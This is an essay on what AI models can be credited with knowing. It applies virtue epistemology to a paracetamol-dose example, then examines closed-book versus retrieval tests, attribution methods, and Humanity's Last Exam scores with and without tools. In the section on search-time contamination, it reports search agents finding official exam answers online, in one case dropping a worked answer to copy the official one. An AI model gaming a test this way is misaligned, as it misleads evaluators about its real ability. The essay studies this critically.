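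Some philosophers think reliability can be enough for knowledge. Fred Adams gives the example of people with replacement lenses after cataracts, who may know what they are looking at from the first moment without knowing why the lenses are reliable. Perhaps this is because they can so easily check that the lenses work. If so, Truetemp might also come to know the temperature after a few years of comparing his thoughts with thermometers. Pritchard similarly allows that a person can integrate an unnoticed device over time if they would respond when it conflicted with their other sources.

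### Does the user have to vet the device?

Pritchard thought the weak condition fitted the extended mind well. Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his memory. In Pritchard's view, Otto deserves credit for what he reads there because he realised his memory was failing, chose the notebook as a remedy and took care to keep it at hand. If Otto didn't know that the notebook was reliable, or why, it would be hard to see his beliefs as knowledge.

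Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, points out that this is not the original Otto. Clark and Chalmers had deliberately left out the reflection, because people don't inspect their own memory before using it. This creates a dilemma. If Otto treats the notebook as something to check, it may give him knowledge, but it looks like outside equipment rather than part of him. If he doesn't, it looks more like part of him, but on Pritchard's account it can't give him knowledge.

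Clark argues that the checking can happen without awareness. On the theory Clark favours, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and estimates how reliable each source currently is, so vision counts for less in fog. Clark imagines Temp2, whose thermometer is wrong every Wednesday, when the helper has the day off. Temp2 sees the word "Wednesday" on a computer screen in the morning, and her brain slowly learns to ignore the thermometer on those days, though she never notices that she distrusts it. If the helper's day off moved to Tuesday, her brain would adjust. Otto's brain can treat the notebook in the same way, so he needn't have vetted it. Clark even drops the requirement, which he finds in Palermos, that the user be able to become aware that a source is failing.

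This brings the credit view very close to reliabilism, the view that a belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Clark says so himself and calls the result a second-order reliabilism, in which one process monitors the reliability of others. That may be a smaller concession than it seems, since much of a basketball player's skill is also unconscious and we still credit the player with it.

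Clark's proposal is also easier to apply to an AI model than a demand for reflection. One example Clark gives of learning by prediction is guessing the next word in a sentence, which is also how language models learn. Training could give a model a habit of discounting certain kinds of page, even if it never reasons about them in words. A tester could check for this habit by showing the model the same false figure on a reputable page and on a dubious one.

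### Interaction in both directions

For Palermos, a process is integrated when it interacts cooperatively with the rest of the person's abilities, each affecting the other. The same standard applies to tools. In some devices for blind people, a camera turns images into touches on the skin. Moving the camera changes the touches, which guide the user's next movement. Palermos argues that this loop makes user and device a single system, because it can't be cleanly divided into inputs from one part and outputs to the other. *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension* treats continuous mutual interaction as both necessary and sufficient for a tool to become part of a mind. This requirement excludes shopping lists and directory services, and so avoids cognitive bloat, the problem of counting too much as part of the mind, which Clark and Chalmers's account faced.

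Palermos also argues that the credit view needs extended minds. An untrained person with a working instrument will get things right after enough practice, while an expert with a faulty one won't, however hard they try. The instrument therefore seems to be the main reason the belief is true, and if knowledge must come from the knower's ability, the instrument has to be part of the knower. But the comparison is uneven, because the untrained person gets time to learn while the expert gets no time to notice and fix the fault. It shows only that getting things right takes both a working instrument and the skill to use it.

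If the test is mutual interaction, a memory file that a model keeps reading and rewriting during a task is more plausibly part of the system that knows than a database the model only reads, however reliable.

### One dose, three routes

A nurse asks an AI model for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) for a healthy adult. The model answers 4 grams, which is the standard figure. It might have got there in any of these ways:

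- (a) It searches the web and repeats the first result.
- (b) It opens three pages. Two give 4 grams and one gives 8. The model rejects the 8, because the usual limit is eight half-gram tablets and the page has evidently confused tablets with grams.
- (c) It queries a drug reference that the developer's instructions tell it to trust.

The philosophers were writing about people, so applying their views to AI models takes some guesswork. It also means supposing, for the sake of argument, that a model can know things.

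| View | (a) First result | (b) Three sources compared | (c) Trusted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greco: ability is the most salient cause | No credit, because the page explains the success | Credit for avoiding the error, and perhaps for the answer | Credit for using the tool correctly, but not for the figure |
| Sosa: partial credit is enough | A small share, for reading the page correctly | A larger share | A small share, with most going to the people who compiled the reference |
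| Lackey: knowledge without credit is possible | None, though the model may know the dose if it would have rejected an absurd one | Some, as for a person who chooses an expert carefully | Little or none, because the developer chose the source |
| Pritchard: a significant contribution, from an integrated process | Too little, unless the web is a safe place to ask about doses | Enough | Enough, if the model would react to a conflict with what it has learned |
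| Clark: monitoring without awareness | Depends on whether training taught the model to discount bad pages | Credit for handling outside equipment with care | Enough, if the model would learn to discount a failing tool; with constant use, the tool may be part of the knower |
| Palermos: two-way interaction | None for the figure, which the model only receives | Credit for the comparison; the search becomes part of the system only if results keep shaping further queries | Credit for running the tool, which stays outside, like a directory |

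The model deserves only limited credit for (b). If it had picked one of its three pages at random, it would have been right two times in three. It also didn't establish the figure, which came from people who studied the drug. But the model did correct an error that a nurse in a hurry might have missed, and that was its own work.

The views disagree most about (c), where the developer vetted the tool and the model was only told the outcome. Pritchard at one point asks anyone who acquires a new device to form a view about whether and why it is reliable. A model that takes the developer's word for this is in Morris's position, except that it trusts someone about the tool rather than about the answer itself. Clark would ask only for some sensitivity to failure, which a tester can check by making the tool return a wrong dose. A model that passes on 40 grams without comment is like Truetemp. One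 that stops at 40 grams but passes on 5 has roughly the ability that Morris used when he avoided drunks. To catch 5 grams, the model would already need a good idea of the correct dose, and then it would hardly need the tool. The same holds for other facts, since a model that is better able to catch a reference's errors about a fact has less need to look that fact up.

### How much credit is enough

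Most of these views rank (b) above the other routes, but they are much less clear about how much credit is enough, because they give no measure for "significant" or "appropriately involved". Page (2017), in *Defending virtue epistemology*, suggests that a person contributes more to a success the more they do to make it safe, meaning that they would still have been right if things had gone slightly differently. If the page with the error had come first, the model would still have given the right dose in (b), but in (a) it would have told the nurse 8 grams. This ranks the two routes convincingly, but safety also comes in degrees, so it doesn't supply a threshold for sufficient credit.

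Greco later let our purposes set the threshold, so that a person's abilities must contribute in a way that regularly serves the relevant need for information. A case from Krist Vaesen, which Clark retells, shows how hard this is to apply. Sissi screens luggage at an airport, and her attention drifts because the job is dull. A new scanner keeps her alert by occasionally projecting a false image of a suspicious object. When Sissi then spots a real suspicious object, she is using her own eyes and training, but she might have missed it without the false images. A harness that makes a model recheck its answers raises the same problem.

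Page credits the success in cases like these to the abilities of an information system that includes the knower, rather than trying to work out the individual's share. Morris therefore knows where the tower is thanks to a system of which he is one part. Greco (2021), in *Virtue epistemology*, describes a related idea, that speaker and hearer sometimes achieve knowledge jointly. This approach works well for Morris, who only wanted to reach the tower, but it is less help to a hospital deciding whether its nurses can use the model on a ward where the drug reference isn't available.

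## A factual question answered from the weights or from a document

A hospital that can't count on having the drug reference needs to know which of the model's correct answers would still be correct without it. For a single fact, a tester can remove the document and ask again, but the result is less informative than it seems, mainly because the same fact is often in both the model's weights and the document.

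### From question to answer

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, describe a set of factual tests called FACTS in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. One of the test questions is "Who played harmonica on the Rockford Files theme song?" The answer is Tommy Morgan.

When a model answers without documents, the network turns each token of the question into a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists, combining information from the other tokens with patterns that training has stored in the weights. If the training text included pages about Morgan, "Tommy" should get a high score as the next token, and running the network again should give "Morgan". The network never opens a record that contains the fact, and nothing in the output indicates where the fact came from.

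Retrieval adds some steps before the answer:

1. The model, or the harness on its behalf, writes a query such as "Rockford Files theme harmonica".
2. A search engine or database compares the query with its documents and returns the closest matches.
3. The harness places text from those matches in the context window, next to the question.
4. The network produces an answer one token at a time, as before. But "Tommy Morgan" is now part of its input, so it can copy the name.

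The last step still uses the weights, which hold the model's ability to read the passage and whatever it had already learned about Morgan.

### Closed-book tests and repeated questions

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) made an early attempt to measure what a model's weights hold. They further trained T5, a Google model that had learned to fill gaps in text, on questions and answers without any documents. They then tested it without documents, which they compared to a closed-book exam. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for the smallest model to 50.1% for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. Extra training on filling in missing names and dates from Wikipedia raised it to 60.5%. On a set of questions from web searches, their best model scored 42.8%, slightly above the best system that consulted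 documents (42.4%).

Later that year, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) compared these tests with their training sets in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. Between 58% and 71% of the test answers also appeared as answers in the training set. About 30% of the test questions had a paraphrase there, which usually differed by only a word or two. For example, one test included the question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and its training set included "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

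They then scored models separately on each kind of question. These are the results for Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine:

| Overlap with the training set | T5, no documents | Fusion-in-Decoder, 100 retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, reworded | 77.2% | 71.3% |
| Same answer, different question | 22.2% | 48.3% |
| Neither | 9.4% | 34.5% |

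T5 did better than the system with documents on questions it had been trained on, and far worse on other questions. Lewis and colleagues also wrote a program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer. The program scored 26.7% overall, while BART, another closed-book model, scored 26.5%.

A model can therefore get a good closed-book score by doing something close to looking up the question in a list stored in its weights. The 9.4% is nearer to what most people mean by knowing things from reading, but those facts must also have come from training text, because nobody can work out who played a harmonica by reasoning alone. For a fact like this, the useful distinction is probably between a model that can give it only when the question has a familiar form and one that can also use it when the question is new.

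### A hundred questions, with and without the document

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 factual questions, first with no document and then with a relevant page for each. The results might look like this:

| | Right with the page | Wrong with the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the page | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong without the page | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

With the pages, the model correctly answered 35 questions that it had got wrong on its own. The score rose by only 30 points, from 50% to 80%, because the model also got 5 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without a page. Those pages may have been out of date.

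To find this out, the tester has to keep the results for each question, not just the two totals. With scores of 50 and 80, the number of questions that the model gets right only with a page could be anything from 30 to 50. Some of the changes may also be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Running the test twice without pages helps to check this. If 4 right answers turn wrong the second time, there is little reason to blame the pages for the 5.

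The table is nearly enough for the hospital, which should expect about 50 right answers without the reference and knows which ones. It is less helpful for working out where the 80 right answers came from, because the model also got 45 of them right without the reference.

### When either source would have been enough

Removing the page doesn't change those 45 answers, so by this test the page had no influence on them. The test that Zhou and colleagues used gives the same result, because it counts information as influential only if the model rarely gives the same answer without it.

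Now suppose the tester edits each of the 45 pages to give a false answer, and the model repeats the false answer 36 times. By this test, the page controls most of those 45 answers. The pages were necessary only for the other 35 of the 80 correct answers. Those 35 would probably follow a false page too, in which case the pages could have changed 71 of the 80.

Both numbers are correct. If two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it, the window still breaks when you take one stone away, but it would be absurd to say that neither stone had anything to do with it.

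Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) discuss a case like this in *ChatGPT, extended*, in which Inga remembers the museum's address but relies on a notebook, as Otto does. They argue that the notebook can still count as part of her mind, so long as it is what guides her. If she reads the entry but follows her memory instead, the notebook doesn't count.

This seems right, but it means we have to find out whether a model used the page or ignored it. Swapping in a page with a false answer is an imperfect test, because it creates a conflict between the page and the weights that wasn't there before. A model might follow the page when the two disagree, but still have answered from the weights when they agreed. Or a model that copied the true page might reject a false one because its answer is absurd. The tester should therefore try several false answers, some more believable than others.

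The wording of an answer can be another clue to its source. Roberts and colleagues asked T5 who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*. The expected answer was Kate Mulgrew, but T5 gave the actor's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew. If T5 had switched to "Kate" after reading a page that used the short form, the wording would have come from the page, though T5 could still have identified the actor from its weights.

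### Scoring each passage

A retrieved context may hold a hundred sentences, and a tester may want to know which of them mattered to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a source supporting an answer, as a citation should, and a source causing the model to give it. If a model misreads a page, for example, the page causes an answer that it doesn't support. A page may also support an answer without having caused it.

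Their method, *ContextCite*, looks for causes:

1. Split the context into sentences and keep the model's original answer.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences and calculate how probable the original answer now is. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the answer's log-odds from the sentences present:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_d v_d

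Here p is the probability of the original answer, v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it isn't, and s₁ is that sentence's score. The term that remains when every sentence is removed is b. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the method traced the answer to two of the context's 98 sentences after 32 rounds of deletion.

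Random deletion helps when two sentences give the same fact. Suppose either one is enough to raise the log-odds from 0 to 4. Deleting them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Random selections leave both out about a quarter of the time, and the formula gives each a score of about 2, splitting the credit equally.

The method can't do the same for the weights, because they are present in every round. If the model can produce the answer from its weights, p stays high whatever the tester deletes, and every sentence scores close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as the right result for an answer that came from training. But the scores would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the page and could also have produced it without the page.

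Looking inside the network might separate these cases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used one simple approach for comparison, which adds up the network's attention to each sentence, meaning how heavily it draws on that sentence's tokens when it produces the answer. This needs no deletions, but a model might attend to a sentence only to compare it with something it already has. A tester could instead train a small classifier on the network's internal activity, using invented facts that appear only in the documents and known facts that the model gives without any documents. But these cases are easy because only one source contains the answer. When both do, nobody has an independent record of which one the model used, so the classifier's verdict can't be checked.

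### Taking the facts out of the weights

Another way to avoid double causes is to build a model that has few facts to recall. The models in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) learned from anonymised text. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 40.3% without documents, and its anonymised-text counterpart scored 3.8%. On questions from another set, SQuAD, the scores were 39.7% and 1.9%. If a model like this answers correctly when given a document, the document almost certainly supplied the fact.

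In tests that supplied a passage, these models were also better at judging how likely they were to be right. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 9.1 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for ordinary models. Conflicts between remembered facts and the passage may partly explain the difference, though the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. But as the paracetamol example showed, such a model is poorly placed to notice an error in the document.

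A developer can also instruct an ordinary model to use only the document. One part of FACTS tests this by giving models documents of up to 32,000 tokens and telling them not to use outside knowledge. OpenAI's o3 gave acceptable answers 36.2% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5 mini did so 58.3% of the time. On factual questions with no document, o3 did better, scoring 57.1% to GPT-5 mini's 16.0%. This reversal shows that knowing many facts and staying within a document are different abilities, though some of o3's failures with documents may have come from misreading them rather than from its weights overriding them.

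### Separate scores for memory and search

FACTS scores answers from the weights separately from answers with search. The first part, Parametric, has 2,104 questions about single facts. All the answers are in Wikipedia, which developers very likely include in their training data. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer without tools. The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps. To answer one, a model must add the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Every model uses the same search engine and chooses when to search.

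| Model | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

Across all 15 models in the December 2025 results, parametric scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4%, and search scores only from 60.0% to 83.8%. A model that knows little can evidently do quite well with a search engine, so a search score alone is a poor guide to what is in the weights. A low parametric score can also mislead. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the parametric questions, but it was right on about half of those it tried.

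The two parts use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores on them doesn't measure how much search helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's nearly equal scores, for example, don't show that search is useless to it. A model may also use its weights in the search part. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues point out that a question is certain to need search only if the answer is missing from the training data, which is hard to guarantee for many models at once. They removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, but another model may know the answers to some of the rest, or know one step of a question and search for the next.

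It is fairer to give the same questions to the same model with search on and off. The test's developers did this with Gemini models of the time, for one group of two-step questions, while they were building the test. Accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it. This is the same comparison as in the table of 100 questions, but the developers report only the totals.

Newer models have pushed both scores up slightly. In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 78.93% on the parametric part and 85.56% on search. It also ranked that model first on the whole suite with an average of 67.71%, which is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8% in December, so the scoring may have changed. AA-Omniscience, a different test of recall, accounts for both correct and false answers on a scale from −100 to +100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon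 AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result, with 54.

### Digital Andy

Smart and colleagues encountered double causes in Digital Andy, a system they built to answer questions about the work of Andy Clark. Clark co-wrote *The extended mind* and is one of the system's three creators. The team split 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into passages. A separate model turned each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When someone asks a question, an app converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and sends them with the question to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model.

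They put 20 questions to the model with and without retrieval, and judged the answers by reading them. Without retrieval and with an ordinary prompt, the model did not recognize Clark's term "wideware", and it responded to "Who is Otto?" with a remark about a Germanic name. With retrieval, it answered both questions correctly.

The model also got both questions right without retrieval when told to impersonate Clark. The information must have been in the weights already, and the ordinary prompt had failed to bring it out. Anyone who removes the documents to see what a model knows should therefore give it a good prompt for answering without them. Otherwise, the test will overstate how much the documents contributed.

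The documents still contributed something. When asked about the "Dark Room Problem", the model made the connection with Clark's work on prediction in the brain only with retrieval. The clearest case is a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, where the answer depended on both the document and how it was divided. The model could answer only when the app searched for single paragraphs, which averaged 156 tokens. When the app searched for whole sections, which averaged 1,146 tokens, it missed the mention of the cat, probably because a brief mention hardly affects the numbers that represent a long passage.

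Smart and colleagues also ask whose memory the store of passages is. In Digital Andy, as with many memory files, the software looks things up, not the model, so it would be just as natural to call the model part of the app's memory system. For this reason Smart, the lead author, concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended mind, though the three don't all agree on how much the point matters. The objection is weaker for systems in which the model starts the search itself when it predicts that an answer from its weights would be poor. These systems should also produce fewer double causes, at least if the model makes that prediction well.

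### A lookup table inside the network

With Digital Andy, it is at least clear what is inside the network and what is outside. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), at DeepSeek and Peking University, describe a less tidy arrangement in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary networks already imitate lookup, and do it wastefully. To recognise a familiar name that spans several tokens, a network uses several of its early layers to reconstruct something that a table could supply at once. Their design, Engram, adds the table:

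1. At each point in the text, Engram takes the last few tokens, such as "Berlin Wall", and ignores differences like capital letters.
2. A fixed formula converts these tokens into row numbers in a very large table, and Engram fetches the numbers stored in those rows. The same tokens always lead to the same rows.
3. A gate controls how much of the entry gets through. Its value is α = σ(h · k / √d), where h is the network's current state, k comes from the table entry, and d is the length of both lists. (The network first rescales h and k.) The function σ keeps α between 0 and 1.
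4. The network adds the result to its current state and carries on.

If the entry doesn't fit the surrounding text, α falls towards zero and the entry has little effect. This helps when a phrase has two meanings or when two phrases share a row.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model that had such a table with one that had no table but used the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. The table raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. In smaller models with a fixed budget, the best results came from giving the table about 20–25% of the parameters that are idle at any one step, and performance suffered when it took most of them.

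When the model is in use, the table can sit in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the AI chip. Moving a table of 100 billion parameters there slowed the system by less than 3%. The table is then a physically separate store that the network reads from, like a database. But training sets its contents along with the rest of the network, and no row contains a sentence that a person could read or correct. In a closed-book test, answers that draw on the table would count as coming from the weights. Harding and Sharadin's rule gives the same result, because every evaluation of the model would hold the table fixed.

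The gate gives a tester a number at each token for how much of the looked-up entry got through, which an ordinary network doesn't provide. This number doesn't show where a fact came from, because the entry for "Berlin Wall" may help the network recognise the phrase without containing anything about when the Wall opened. A tester could switch the table off and ask for the date again, but even if the model still got it right, the table might have supplied the date the first time.

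## Humanity's Last Exam with and without code and web search

To answer a question about who played the harmonica, a model only needs to recall or read a name. Harder questions may also need reasoning and calculation, so tools can help in more ways. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult academic questions for AI models, has many questions of this kind. Developers often report HLE scores both with and without tools, and the two can differ by more than 15 percentage points.

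### The exam

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised the exam. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the public version has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another is for which kinds of graph a certain random process settles into a uniform distribution. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest have short answers that another model compares with the official ones.

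The organisers wanted questions that the models of the time could not answer, so contributors had to test each one on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to reviewers with graduate degrees, who helped improve them. The best were then chosen in a second round of review.

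The rules also excluded questions that were easy to look up. After the release, the organisers searched for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, checked them by hand, and removed any whose answers were easy to find. They keep another set of questions private, which should reveal whether a model does well on the public ones only because it trained on them.

Phan and colleagues describe the exam as a measure of technical knowledge and reasoning. They say a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but wouldn't by itself show that a model can do research. After auditing a sample of 200 questions, the organisers estimated that experts disagree with about 15% of the official answers, so a model that scored 100% would be giving some answers that experts dispute.

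Questions that test knowledge need different rules about tools from questions that test reasoning. A search could defeat the purpose of the hummingbird question, which mostly tests whether someone knows an obscure fact. The graph question mostly tests reasoning, so a model that looked up the definitions would still have most of the work to do.

### Two scores for each model

Scale AI's official leaderboard concentrates on models without tools, as Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* points out. A developer that published only a score with tools would therefore make its model hard to compare with the others. These are developers' figures for eight models:

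| Model | No tools | With tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2% | 49.0% | 15.8 |

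"With tools" doesn't mean the same thing in every row. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which gives the scores for Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the two Claude 4.6 models, describes the tools as code and a search engine that skips a list of blocked sites. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different set-ups in their own tests. According to notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic let Mythos Preview search the web, open pages, run code and use up to 3 million tokens per question, and the harness condensed the model's earlier work every 50,000 tokens. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* notes that DeepSeek's model card doesn't specify the tools. The other two pairs of scores are Anthropic's figures, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* and in a reader's summary of the *System Card* for Mythos 5.

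Comparisons between developers are therefore rough, but allowing tools can change the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.4 points without tools and lost to it by 1.7 points with them. DeepSeek's model was slightly behind Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools and 8.6 points ahead with them.

The newer Claude models also gained less from tools. Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools, but the two scored almost the same with them. The newer model may have in its weights some of the facts that the older one had to look up, or the remaining questions may be ones where neither search nor code helps much. We can't tell which from the total scores. We also can't tell how much of a gain came from search and how much from code, because the developers turned on both together. Measuring each tool's contribution would take two more runs, one with each tool alone.

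Some newer reports leave out the score without tools. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists only scores with tools, 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists the exam under "Agentic search", although the organisers had tried to keep out questions that a search could answer.

### A fact, a calculation or the answer itself

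If a model doesn't know the answer to the hummingbird question, finding it online requires the model to recognise that it doesn't know, guess which terms an anatomist would use, pick the right paper from several about birds' tails, and understand that paper well enough to extract the right number. The model does all of that work itself, but the number comes from whoever dissected the hummingbird.

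Code supplies something different. Take a much easier question: in a class of 30 children, how likely is it that at least two share a birthday? Adding up all the ways in which birthdays could match would be a mess. It is simpler to work out the chance that they all differ, and subtract it from 1:

1 − (365 × 364 × … × 336) / 365³⁰ ≈ 0.706

The model has to come up with this, and the program does the multiplication. If the model didn't subtract from 1, the program would still return 0.294, and the model would have to detect that this answers the opposite question.

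The model can instead write a program that generates a million random classes and counts those with a shared birthday. This also gives about 70.6%, and the model doesn't have to think of subtracting from 1. Code can therefore replace some of the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, and a tester who sees only the answer can't tell which program the model wrote.

Schools have had this problem with calculators for decades, and their rules depend on what an exam is meant to measure. In England, pupils taking GCSE mathematics, usually at 16, sit three papers and can use a calculator on two of them. Arithmetic is part of what examiners want to test on the third paper, but on the other two it mostly gets in the way of the problems. Even on those two, pupils can't use a calculator that does symbolic algebra or connects to the internet, because it could do what some of the questions are testing.

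On a probability test, an ordinary calculator would be fine for the birthday question. A program that simulates a million classes is closer to the kind of calculator schools forbid, because it removes the need for the one idea in the question. Following the schools' approach for HLE would mean deciding what each of its 2,500 questions tests and which tools would spoil it. Reporting two totals is a compromise that takes much less work.

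A search can also return the exam question with its official answer. The model then only has to recognise the question and copy the answer, which doesn't require the knowledge or reasoning the question was meant to test.

### When the answers are online

People who test AI models have long worried that exam questions get into the training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, studied a newer problem, in which an agent comes across the answers while taking the test. They gave three search agents from Perplexity all of HLE and two other tests, and recorded every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if an agent retrieved a copy of the test from one popular dataset-sharing site.

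This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, about 1% of questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2–4% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On HLE, one agent was over 10 points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and another was over 20 points more accurate. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and gave that instead.

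To check whether the contaminated questions were just easier, Han and colleagues blocked the site and asked them again. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. There were so few of them that this can't have changed an agent's overall HLE score by more than about half a point. Search as a whole mattered far more, roughly tripling one agent's score.

Copies on other sites may have contributed to that. In another run, the agents could retrieve only pages from before the exam's release. Their HLE scores were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that later pages, such as copies and discussions of the exam, had helped. The true effect could be larger, because date filters leak. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, a 2026 audit, tested this on forecasting questions by limiting searches to pages from before a cut-off date. The search results still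 revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Perplexity's filter is different, but if it leaks too, the agents could still have seen some later pages.

Agents find the answers much more often on some tests than on others. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent, on six sets of medical questions. Another model judged whether the material the agent retrieved included the answer. On one set that people also checked by hand, this model caught 83% of the cases. The agent came across the answers to 3 of 149 HLE questions and to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian medical entrance exams. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it found the official answer, and 79% one step later. Pages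 that had the question without the answer didn't reliably help.

Wang and colleagues say that contamination can raise scores on the HLE questions by up to 4%, which seems too high for copying alone. The agent got all three exposed questions right, but copying those answers would have added at most 2 points to its score of 24.8%. The 4% seems to come from comparing its score on all 149 questions with its score on those where no exam-related site appeared in the search results, and those questions may have been harder.

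Finding the answers doesn't always raise a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. It must therefore have answered at least 57 of those 60 correctly without search, so they are another case where either the weights or the page would have been enough.

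### Skilful searching

An agent that finds the official answer may have searched very well, and it deserves credit if it picked out an unusual phrase to search for, opened the right page among dozens and recognised a reworded version of the question. But the exam questions are about tendons and graphs, and the agent succeeded through a skill that has little to do with either. The same search would have worked just as well in a subject the model knew nothing about.

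A copied answer is also poor evidence of how well the agent will do on new problems. A new chemistry problem has no official answer for the agent to find, so a score that includes copied answers is too high an estimate of how well it will solve such problems. Changing a number in the question would expose the copying, as changing the date did in the Berlin example.

Han and colleagues' definition suggests a reason to let the model read the anatomist's paper but not the official answers, even though both are other people's work. The definition covers only material that derives from the test itself. The page of official answers exists only because of the exam, whereas the anatomist's paper would exist without it, and a zoologist with the same question could find it.

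This distinction is harder to apply when the questions come from published papers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. It found none of the answers to 100 MedQA questions, but they report a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, a set based on PubMed articles. They treat this as contamination, which it may be in a test of reasoning, but a doctor who asks an agent a medical question would presumably want it to find the article that answers it.

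Developers have started to take precautions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss HLE and had another model read the record of every run. Anthropic marked an answer wrong if the record confirmed that the model had taken it from a source about the exam. This is strict, because the model may have been able to work out the answer itself, as Gemini could for most of its 60. But marking the answer right would be worse, because nothing in the run shows that the model could have worked it out.

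### The case for each score

The score without tools is closer to what the exam's organisers wanted to measure, which was knowledge and reasoning. They selected questions by trying them on models, mostly without search. Scores without tools are also easier to compare, because they don't depend on which developer has the better search engine. Trott gives a scientific reason for treating models with and without tools separately. Some researchers want to know whether learning from language alone is enough to develop an ability such as understanding what other people think. If a model shows that ability only with an added memory system, its success doesn't support the view that language is enough.

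But a score without tools can be contaminated too. The exam has been public since early 2025, and Anthropic gives Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so its training data could include the questions and answers. Test makers often add a marker text that lets developers recognise and exclude copies, but Han and colleagues found copies of HLE with the marker removed. Blocking websites during a test doesn't remove answers that are already in the model's weights. The exam's private questions are a better safeguard, as long as they stay private.

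The case for testing with tools is that people use models with tools. A chemist who needs a correct yield doesn't care whether the network or a program did the multiplication, and a test that forbids code may penalise a model for mistakes it would never make in use. As with Trott's maths tutor, the test should allow the tools that the model has in use. A score reached with 3 million tokens of searching and calculating is a poor guide to how well a product will do if it stops after a few searches.

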